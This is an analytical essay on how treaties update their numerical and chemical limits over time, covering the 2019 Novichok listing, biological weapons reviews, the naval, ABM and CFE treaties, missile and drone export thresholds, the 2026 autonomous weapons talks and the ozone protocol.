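Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the Soviet programme that developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, later made some of their structures public. The Scientific Advisory Board looked into the subject in 2011 while preparing for the 2013 review conference. Nothing came of this, according to Kelle (2022) in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, because the published structures contradicted one another and the Board could find no data to confirm which of them, if any, were real. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, adds that delegates in the later debate often worried about proliferation, since readers could learn from an exact entry on a public list which molecule is worth making.

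The review process had therefore produced a warning seven years early, but no government acted on it, and those that knew more than the Board did not share what they knew.

#### From Salisbury to a proposal

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was very probably involved, and Russia called the charge unfounded. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed that the chemical was the one Britain had identified. The OPCW did not name the substance in its report and avoided the word "Novichok" in its official papers throughout the affair.

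On 4 April, Guatemala's delegate raised the possibility of a change under Article XV. Two weeks later, Russia asked the Director-General to draft one and Italy wanted the secretariat's experts to propose measures, but neither government made a formal proposal of its own. The Director-General consulted the Scientific Advisory Board, which reported in early July, three days after the Amesbury poisoning. It recommended that the parties consider whether the schedules needed changing and asked them to share what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged sending anything. It supplied published papers and patents that it had been citing as evidence that Western countries had invented the agents, but Kelle finds that the papers did not show this.

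The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October. Russia followed six weeks later with a package of five proposals. Their progress through Article XV shows that its deadlines determine part of the timetable and politics determines the rest.

| Step | Time allowed | Joint proposal | Russian proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | None set | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
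| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days from submission | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Objection | 90 days | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Decision by the Conference | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, in modified form |
| Notice to the parties | None set | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
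| Entry into force | 180 days from notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Council met its deadline for the joint proposal on the last possible day. If nobody had objected, the change would have taken effect around mid-October 2019. Russia's objection delayed it by nearly eight months, largely because the Conference of all the parties normally meets once a year, in November. The joint proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force.

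#### Seven molecules or 300 billion

The two sides disagreed about how broadly to define the chemicals on the list. Apart from ring-shaped variants and salts, the joint proposal described two families of molecules, each with a fixed core and four positions where the attached carbon chain could have up to ten atoms. Kelle counts 880 options at each of two positions and 386,760 combinations at the other two, which multiply to about 300 billion possible molecules. Russia's version of the two families allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position and covered seven molecules.

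Russia objected that some molecules in the broad families might be barely toxic. This is a fair point about chemistry, but including them imposed almost no burden. The Scientific Advisory Board had found no commercial source or use for any of the families it examined, so hardly any honest company had to fill in a form. The breadth of the families also meant that a chemist trying to evade the list would have had to search much more widely for an unlisted agent. Independent academics made the opposite complaint, that both proposals still missed some types of new agent.

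Russia's three remaining proposals went beyond the joint text. One covered a Novichok agent outside the two families. Another covered a group of carbamates, nerve poisons unrelated to Novichoks, which the US Army had patented in the 1980s. The last covered a group of 14 structures, but the Director-General found that this group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The Council rejected the whole package because of this group, although most members were content with the other four parts.

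In the compromise, according to Costanzi Research, the website of the chemist Stefano Costanzi, Russia replaced its own two narrow families with the broad Western wording and dropped the last group. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that Russia changed its position after the others accepted its additions. The Conference adopted both proposals together in November. The CWC Coalition reports that no delegation asked to speak, that adoption took a few seconds, and that the delegates then applauded.

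Russia may also have realized that it would lose a vote. At the same session, the Conference passed the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19, with Russia opposed, well above the two-thirds majority required for matters of substance. A government so outnumbered can delay a change to the schedules and bargain over it, but cannot block it. If the Conference had worked only by consensus, as the NPT's review conferences do, Russia could have kept Novichoks off the schedules indefinitely.

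#### What the listing changed, and what it left out

Using a Novichok was already illegal before the Chemical Weapons Convention listed these agents in 2020, but the listing added reporting requirements and inspections. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), if a laboratory was already working with one of the newly listed chemicals at an undeclared site, the state had until 2 October 2020 to declare the site if the work was to continue into 2021. Inspectors would then visit as soon as possible. From 7 June, both governments involved in any transfer of these chemicals between states had to notify the OPCW. The secretariat had to work out most of these dates by analogy, because the convention allows changes to the list but sets no deadlines for the declarations those changes require.

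Under Article XV the change bound all parties on the same day, but some countries took longer to put it into national law. The Government of Canada gives 5 February 2021 as the date it entered into force for Canada.

Governments seem to have declared work with the new chemicals. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023, including 84 from the new Schedule 1 entries. Chemists also added reference data on the new agents to the database that OPCW laboratories use to identify samples, which may be the most useful result.

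The parties left three gaps that Costanzi and the political scientist Gregory Koblentz have urged them to close. They listed no precursors (ingredients) for Novichoks, although Schedule 1 lists the last ingredients of older nerve agents. They also omitted another family that Mirzayanov had described, and listed Russia's extra agent as a single molecule, without its chemical relatives.

The decision to list one agent without related chemicals mattered almost at once. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that was on no schedule. Its structure combined features of one of the new families and of the agent that the parties had listed alone. An entry for that agent's whole family might have covered it. Kelle rightly concludes that no list will ever be complete, but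 the case also shows that an entry's wording matters about as much as how often the parties revise it.

### Smaller adjustments

The 2019 decision was the first change to the list of chemicals, but the parties had used Article XV before. Saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish, is on Schedule 1, but laboratories need tiny amounts of it to test seafood. The convention required 30 days' notice of any transfer abroad, however small. In September 1998 the OPCW brought together ten scientists from six countries to discuss the problem (OPCW, *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin*, 1998). Under a new paragraph that took effect on 31 October 1999, a government sending 5 milligrams or less of the toxin for medical or diagnostic purposes only has to give notice by the time of the transfer.

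The new rule took effect thirteen months after the seminar, which is quick by treaty standards. It helped that the change eased a burden and threatened nobody. Finland changed its own law in time for the day the rule took effect, according to OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). In Germany, a regulation with the same wording did not reach the upper house until 2003 (Bundesrat, 2003).

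Industry cared much more about mixtures. Under the annex, companies generally need not declare a mixture that contains a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical, but the annex left the Conference to define "low". In 2000 the Conference set the limit at 30% for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals. A plant that handles 10 tonnes of a mixture containing 25% thiodiglycol therefore uses 2.5 tonnes of the chemical, well above the 1-tonne threshold, but does not have to declare it. The Conference did not agree on limits for the more dangerous Schedule 2A chemicals until 2009, when it exempted mixtures of 1% or less, and those of up to 10% if the plant's annual amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold.

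Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took twelve years from its entry into force to agree on a percentage threshold, but less than two years to list several families of nerve agent. The nerve agents were a more serious matter, but hardly anyone sold them, whereas the threshold determined which factories in which countries had to disclose their activities.

#### Drugs that act on the brain

The hardest question about new chemistry was what the ban itself covered. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, a term its negotiators left vague so they could agree on a text. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the aerosol. The convention's schedules did not settle whether this was law enforcement or the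 use of a chemical weapon, because the drugs were not listed and the answer depended on the purpose of their use.

In 2003 the Scientific Advisory Board thought it unlikely that anyone would find a drug that could knock people out with a sufficient margin between the effective dose and the lethal one. By 2008 it reported that faster drug discovery had turned up many compounds that act very selectively on the central nervous system, and that some of the research was causing concern. The 2013 review conference debated the subject at length. Australia, Switzerland and the United States then spent years preparing a decision, which the annual Conference adopted by 85 votes to 10 in December 2021. The decision records the understanding that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

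This was an interpretation, so it changed no article or schedule and did not need ratification. Russia and nine other governments voted against it, so it is weaker than it looks because it does not record an agreement among all the parties.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules and names no organisms. Article I forbids biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article XII set the first review conference for five years after entry into force and required the parties to take account of relevant new scientific and technological developments.

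The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have held nine reviews, the last in 2022. They began by confirming how broadly the convention applies. In 1980 they declared that Article I covered recent developments, including genetic engineering. In 1986 they affirmed that it applied to artificially created agents as well as natural ones. In 1996 they agreed that the convention forbids the use of biological weapons, although Article I does not mention use. These statements stopped any government from claiming that a new technique had created a loophole. They were also easy to agree on because they did not require any laboratory to change its work.

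The reviews did less to show whether states were complying. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and they extended the scheme in 1991, but many governments have never submitted a report. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary states, was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The general ban made the whole programme illegal, but for nearly two decades this had no practical effect. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

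The parties then tried to add inspections. The 1991 review commissioned a technical study, a special conference in 1994 set up negotiations, and by 2001 the negotiators had a draft protocol. Although the treaty itself is purely purpose-based, they had to include a list of agents and toxins to decide which sites governments would declare. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The review conference that year broke up without a result and resumed in 2002 to approve little more than a programme of annual meetings. The 2006 conference created a small support office in Geneva, but there is still no inspectorate.

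The Biological Weapons Convention has no counterpart to the Chemical Weapons Convention's Scientific Advisory Board. Delegations bring their own experts to review conferences, which are five or more years apart, although the field's tools can change within a year. In December 2022 the ninth review conference set up a working group whose tasks included designing a permanent mechanism to assess scientific developments and advise the parties. Governments agreed fairly widely that they wanted one, but disagreed about whether it should be a small panel of experts or a body open to every party. They also linked the mechanism to other demands, particularly for more help with peaceful biology. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and was still negotiating in August of that year. Any part of the package left unresolved will go to the tenth review conference, due no later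 than 2027.

### What a purpose-based ban protects

The legal case for defining chemical weapons by their purpose is strong. The Salisbury attackers gained no legal advantage by choosing an unlisted agent, and Britain could accuse Russia of hiding a weapons programme that dated from the 1970s without waiting for the schedules to be revised. If the convention had banned only listed chemicals, the two countries would have argued in 2018 about whether the attack violated it.

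Routine inspections of plants that handle listed chemicals require no accusation, because they happen periodically and the host government expects them. For an unlisted agent, one government usually has to accuse another. The convention lets states ask each other for clarification, call in OPCW experts or demand a challenge inspection, and all of these methods cover any toxic chemical. But no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, and the milder methods need some cooperation. After the Navalny poisoning, Russia proposed an OPCW visit that never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put four formal questions to Russia. Russia sent back many documents without answering the questions, and accused several European governments of misusing the convention. Fifty-five states repeated the request the next month but took it no further.

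Officials who are not chemists also find it hard to apply a ban based on purpose. A customs officer can look up a name on a list, but cannot tell what a buyer intends or, in many cases, whether a molecule belongs to an open-ended chemical family. Kelle describes software that compares chemical structures automatically, but notes that somebody still has to turn it into a tool for non-specialists. Until then, border officials will tend to assume that unlisted chemicals are allowed.

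Kelle proposed that the 2023 review conference reaffirm the general purpose criterion and state plainly that it also covers attacks on individuals. This would have required no new procedure, but the conference ended without an agreed document and so made no such statement.

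## What happened to numerical limits on weapons when technology moved?

Governments have tried to limit the tonnage of battleships, the reach of missile defences, the number of tanks in Europe, the export of missiles and the use of undetectable mines. When one of these limits became outdated, the parties usually managed to agree on a better one. But two of the most carefully negotiated revisions, to treaties on missile defence and on conventional forces, never took effect because the governments disagreed about other issues. The limit itself was the main problem only for drone exports.

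A limit can fail because its number is outdated, or because a party no longer wants the bargain behind it. Article XXI of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty provided for each case separately. Any party could call a conference if a "change of circumstances" affected its security at sea, and the United States also had to arrange one after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. A rough test to distinguish the two cases is whether the departing government would have stayed if the treaty had set a different number that still served its purpose. If so, a review could have repaired the treaty, but it could do little if the government wanted what the treaty existed to prevent.

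### Warships: the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had their own allowances. Other warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, with no limit on their number.

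Japan had political reasons for accepting 60% of the American tonnage. The head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, which would make it less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Article XIX also barred new fortifications and naval bases in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, so an American fleet fighting near Japan would have been far from a well-equipped dockyard.

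The negotiators knew that aircraft and submarines were changing naval war and made some provision for this. They classed every carrier then afloat or under construction as experimental, so that its owner could replace it at any age. They also let navies add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship to protect it against air or submarine attack. The United States soon stretched this allowance to cover two new carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000.

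The rules for smaller ships caused trouble first. The first treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not total cruiser tonnage, so the navies competed to build cruisers at the limit of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. A ship also counted as a carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so in 1929 Japan laid down the *Ryūjō*, designed at about 8,000 tons, which would not have counted against its carrier allowance. The technical conference under Article XXI was not due until after August 1931, but Britain proposed dealing with its agenda at the London Naval Conference of 1930. There the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the new treaty counted carriers of any size. The parties had closed both gaps within seven years of the first treaty's entry into force.

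They could not do the same for the ratio between the fleets. By 1934 Japan wanted equality with the United States and Britain, and in December it gave notice to end the Washington treaty. Under Article XXIII, notice from one power ended the treaty for all. Equal tonnage would have made Japan dominant in the western Pacific, an outcome the other two had signed the treaty to prevent, so no number could have satisfied both sides. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936 without a successor that bound all the rivals, as New START's did in February 2026.

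Britain, France and the United States signed a second London treaty in March 1936, with limits that could change under conditions set in advance. It cut the maximum gun calibre to 14 inches, but the figure would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not accepted the cut by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit went back to 16. Another clause let the parties exceed the 35,000-ton limit if an outsider did so, and in 1938, suspecting that Japan was building larger ships, they raised it to 45,000. The *Yamato*, which Japan had laid down the year before, displaced more than 60,000. These changes were quick by treaty standards because the parties had already agreed on what would justify them, but the clauses only let them raise limits in response to Japan.

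Battleship tonnage was also becoming an outdated measure of naval strength. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank two British capital ships off Malaya. However, the declining value of battleships had not led any country to leave the treaty. Japan, which did leave, was spending heavily on the biggest battleships ever built.

### Missile defences: the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was meant to keep the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's long-range missiles. If neither could shoot down the other's missiles, neither would need to build more to get through. The terms, reproduced in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, allowed each country to defend two areas, reduced to one in 1974, with a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 interceptor missiles. Article XIV required a review every five years. Article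 XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise problems between reviews.

The first review, in 1977, found that the treaty needed no amendment. After the second review, the US-USSR Standing Consultative Commission (1982) reported that both governments had reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty's aims.

#### An attempt to change the meaning

In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop defences in space, tried to loosen the treaty without revising it. The 1972 negotiators had agreed to discuss limits on any future defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. The administration argued that it could develop and test these devices, even in space, until such a discussion produced limits. Many senators objected that this was not the treaty they had approved. Congress restricted funding for such tests, and in 1993 the Clinton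 administration returned to the older reading.

Accusations of cheating dominated the third review, held in August 1988 in the middle of this quarrel. *National Security Decision Directive 313* (Foreign Relations of the United States) instructed the American delegation to get the Soviet Union to dismantle radars at Krasnoyarsk and Gomel, and to settle as many other compliance questions as possible. The USSR delegation's *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) denied that the Krasnoyarsk radar fell under the treaty, but offered to dismantle its equipment if both sides would observe the treaty "in the form in which it was signed in 1972". It also accused the United States of having illegal radars in Greenland and Britain. The two delegations could not agree on a joint statement. The following year, the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the Krasnoyarsk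 radar had broken the treaty.

#### The 1,400-kilometre problem

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against "strategic" ballistic missiles but did not specify what range made a missile strategic. The parties relied on a companion agreement on offensive weapons, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, covered submarines carrying a Soviet missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. A defence designed to stop missiles with a longer range could therefore count as an ABM system.

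This did little harm in 1972. By the 1990s, however, both countries had retired their short-range submarine missiles, while China had the CSS-2, a regional weapon with a range of 3,500 kilometres. Iraq's Scud attacks in the 1991 Gulf War had also increased American interest in theatre defences, which protect troops and allies from missiles fired within a region. The implied threshold was now too low to separate these defences from the ones the treaty was meant to limit.

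The United States raised the question at the fourth review in the autumn of 1993, according to FAS (1996). In their communiqué, the delegations agreed only that it remained important to keep the treaty viable "in view of political and technological changes". The bargaining then moved to the Standing Consultative Commission and took four years.

Both sides were willing to use speed as the proxy, because a ballistic missile has to go faster to fly farther. If a missile's engine stops near the ground at speed v, and air resistance is ignored, its maximum range is 2R·arcsin(q/(2 − q)), where R is the Earth's radius, g is the acceleration due to gravity and q is v²/gR. A speed of 3 kilometres a second gives a range of about 1,000 kilometres, 3.5 gives 1,400, 5 gives 3,200 and 7 gives 8,900. The United States wanted a limit of 5 kilometres a second on target speed, which would not restrict its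 theatre defence programmes. Russia feared that those defences could stop some of its long-range missiles, and wanted a lower limit on target speed and a limit on the interceptors themselves.

| Point at issue | First US position | Russian position | Agreements of September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest target in tests | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest-range target in tests | No separate limit | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
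| Interceptor speed | No limit | 3 km/s | No limit, but only systems at or below 3 km/s are automatically legal |
| What makes a defence an ABM system | Capability shown in a test | Any such capability | Test results for slower interceptors; each country judges its own faster ones |
| Interceptors based in space | Allowed for theatre defence | Banned | Banned |

The new limits were closely fitted to particular weapons. The US Army's most advanced theatre interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres a second, just slow enough for the automatic exemption, and the target limits matched the Chinese CSS-2. The limits would probably have needed revising again by the 2010s, when China introduced a regional missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. Still, they were far better than the 1,400-kilometre figure for distinguishing the two kinds of defence.

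#### Why the repair failed

The agreements were to take effect together with a memorandum naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Opponents of the treaty in the US Senate forced President Clinton to promise to submit the memorandum for approval, in part because they wanted a debate on the whole treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Acronym Institute reports that eight senators wrote to him in October 1998 that the treaty had lapsed and would stay lapsed unless the Senate approved the memorandum. That same month, all the parties reaffirmed the treaty's "fundamental importance" at the end of its fifth review. The Arms Control Association records that Clinton never submitted the memorandum. As a result, the 1997 numbers never took effect.

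In 2000 the Clinton administration proposed a further change to the ABM Treaty that would allow a limited national defence with 100 interceptors in Alaska. Russia refused. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. In its note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. It said it therefore had to defend its national territory, which Article I of the treaty forbade.

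The spread of missile technology was certainly part of why the United States left the treaty. But it had weakened the American reason for having the treaty at all, and a better line between theatre and strategic defences could not restore that reason. The review clause worked reasonably well, since it put the 1,400-kilometre problem on the agenda in 1993. If the Senate had been willing to approve the result, the number would have been corrected, and the United States would very likely still have left.

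### Tanks and guns: the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty

The Senate had extracted Clinton's promise by attaching a condition to its approval of an unrelated agreement, which had come out of a review conference for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE treaty in November 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Lower ceilings applied in certain zones, including the northern and southern flanks, to stop either side from massing its forces there. Article XXI called for a review conference 46 months after entry into force and every five years after that.

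Political change, rather than weapons technology, had undermined these limits before the treaty entered into force. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December. Eight former Soviet republics divided the Soviet allotment among themselves in 1992. Russia had much of its army in the flank zone, which included the areas around St Petersburg and the North Caucasus, and from 1994 it was fighting a war in Chechnya. When the flank ceilings became binding in November 1995, Russia was over them.

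At the first review conference of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, held in Vienna in May 1996, the parties agreed to shrink the flank zone and gave Russia three more years to comply. The change took effect a year later. This is one of the clearest successes of any review clause. The conference met when the problem was acute, and the governments with most to lose from a larger Russian force nearby, including Norway and Turkey, preferred a looser limit to an open Russian violation.

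The parties then addressed the larger problem that the treaty still divided Europe between two alliances, one of which no longer existed. They signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul in November 1999, replacing the bloc totals with a ceiling for each country's own forces and another for all forces on its territory. All 30 parties had to ratify it, but only four did, including Russia. The NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia kept the promises it had made in Istanbul to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia denied that the two matters were connected. It suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members suspended the treaty in response.

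Guided weapons and, later, drones made a count of tanks a poorer guide to military strength, which might eventually have ended the treaty. But a dispute over where Russian soldiers were stationed stopped the revision. The parties had already agreed on the ceilings, which had no bearing on the dispute, and were using ratification as leverage. The same thing had happened to the ABM agreements, and it is a risk for any revised number that legislatures have to approve.

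### Missiles and drones: the Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a common export policy, not a treaty, so it does not need ratification. Seven industrial countries set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest rule covers any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse to export these systems except on rare occasions. The payload was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was about what an attacker would need in a compact region such as the Middle East. Less capable systems and most components fall into a second category, in which each government decides case by case.

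The Missile Technology Control Regime has no clause setting a date for review, but its members meet every year and their technical experts often revise the detailed equipment list. The members change the rules by consensus. The threshold of 300 kilometres in range and 500 kilograms in payload has not changed since 1987.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's main threshold, a 500-kilogram payload carried 300 kilometres, still works fairly well for ballistic missiles but less well for drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly some 1,850 kilometres, so its export falls under the same near-ban as that of a nuclear-capable missile. Yet the Reaper is a slow aircraft that returns to base, and a fighter jet, which carries more and flies faster, is outside the regime because it has a pilot. The threshold can also be too lenient. Iran's Shahed-136, a cheap attack drone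 that Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities in large numbers, carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms more than 1,000 kilometres. Because its payload is so small, the rules restrict its export less than the Reaper's.

Payload and range have become an outdated measure for drones, like the speeds once used in export limits on computers, and changing the numbers would not solve this. Raising the payload limit enough to exempt the Reaper would also exempt many ballistic missiles, while lowering it enough to cover the Shahed would also cover many harmless aircraft. Members would have to add another quantity to the limits.

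The United States proposed that members treat drones below a certain speed as belonging to the second category, but failed to get consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would do so on its own for drones that could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour. That limit was sensible, since a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at nearly 900. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said that it would review exports of large drones the way it reviewed exports of crewed military aircraft. Neither announcement changed the text of the regime.

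Commercial rivalry explains much of the hurry. China, which is not a member, had been selling armed drones to Middle Eastern governments that Washington had refused to sell them to. But the technical complaint was valid regardless of lost sales. Of the five cases, this is the only one where the numerical limit itself had plainly failed.

#### Reinterpretation in place of revision

A government that reinterprets an old rule can change its effect immediately, without other members' votes. In the MTCR, where each government has always made its own export decisions, this breaks no law. Reinterpretation is much riskier under a binding treaty, as the Reagan administration found in 1985 when Congress resisted.

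If one member can reinterpret the rule unilaterally, so can the others. If the United States may decide that a slow drone is really an aircraft, Russia may decide that some missile it wants to sell is really something else, and the members then no longer follow the same rule, even though they share a text. A government that wants stricter limits on its own exports can simply refuse more licences. It needs to reinterpret the rule only when it wants to do something the rule appears to forbid. As a substitute for revision, unilateral reinterpretation is therefore likely to loosen thresholds that are too strict and leave unchanged those that are too lax, such as the treatment of the Shahed.

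### Mines, lasers and autonomous weapons: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, can add rules without changing the old ones. The convention is a short framework, and the restrictions are in protocols on particular weapons. Each state can accept or decline each protocol. At a review conference, now held every five years, the parties can adopt a new protocol or amend an existing one if they reach consensus.

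The first review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in several sessions in 1995 and 1996, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to depend on them. It also rewrote the protocol on landmines, because manufacturers had learned to build mines almost entirely of plastic, which metal detectors could not find. Under the new rule, an anti-personnel mine must give common detectors a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron in a single piece.

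This threshold is well designed because it specifies the signal and leaves the material to the manufacturer, so a new plastic or alloy does not create a loophole. Its weakness is that states could put off compliance for up to nine years. The same protocol limits failure rates for mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

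Later attempts to extend these numbers were less successful. At the 2006 review conference, the United States and others wanted to extend the 8-gram rule to anti-vehicle mines. Russia, China and several other states refused, and about two dozen governments declared that they would follow such a rule anyway. In 2011 the parties failed to agree on a protocol limiting cluster munitions. The numbers under discussion were workable in both cases, but states with large stocks of these weapons did not want to replace them.

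#### The 2026 review conference

The fifth review conference set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). Once a person activates them, these weapons select and attack targets without further human approval. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report set out elements for an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

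The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. Diplomats said that some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The talks ended past 4 a.m. on the Saturday, after hours of argument over a few words.

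Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that they would then decide whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. He called the result an important achievement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also welcomed it, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. But she was disappointed that the procedural disputes had kept the review conference from examining how states were carrying out the existing convention.

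Governments have made some progress, since they have now agreed to write something after more than ten years of only discussing the subject. An outdated threshold cannot explain the delay, because there is no threshold yet and the experts had already reached consensus on what an instrument might contain. The remaining question is whether the states most able to build these weapons will accept a legal obligation. They can veto one, just as the five nuclear-weapon states can veto amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

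The International Committee of the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument. Some observers and former military officers quoted by InfoCom think governments should be ready to move the talks to a forum that does not require consensus. States disappointed by the CCW have done this twice, banning anti-personnel mines in 1997, a year after the 8-gram rule, and cluster munitions in 2008. More than a hundred countries have joined each of those treaties, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

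## How did the ozone and shipping treaties revise their numbers?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, have revised its limits in seven rounds, nearly always to make them stricter. Each round took effect within about ten months without ratification. Governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) have cut the sulphur allowed in ship fuel from 4.5% to 0.5% through tacit acceptance, so they did not have to ratify the lower limits. Fast procedures helped in both cases but cannot be the whole explanation, because the Chemical Weapons Convention also has a fast procedure and its parties have changed its list of chemicals only once.

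### How the ozone treaty changes a limit

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Nobody can measure the leaks from every refrigerator, so the Montreal Protocol limits each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. It also weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne does to ozone compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country that consumes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1) and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) has a weighted consumption of 180 tonnes.

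The consolidated text in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out how the parties change these limits:

1. At least every four years, the parties assess the limits under Article 6. They convene panels of experts at least a year beforehand, and the panels report within a year.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
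3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment under Article 2(9), provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The UN, which keeps the treaty's records, notifies the parties. The adjustment normally binds all of them six months later.

The panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. They published their first reports in 1989. According to *Assessment Panels*, the technology panel also reports every year on alternatives to the controlled chemicals. Many of its members work in the industries that use those chemicals, so the parties learn early which replacements are practical.

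The parties have never voted on an adjustment, but a government that holds out knows that the others could outvote it. The original rule, in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' consumption, which protected the industrial countries. In 1990 the parties replaced this requirement with separate majorities of developing and industrial countries, which gave developing countries as a group a veto as well.

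Adjustments can change the limits and weights only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

### From halving CFCs to ending them

The 1987 text froze developed countries' CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then required cuts to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years longer.

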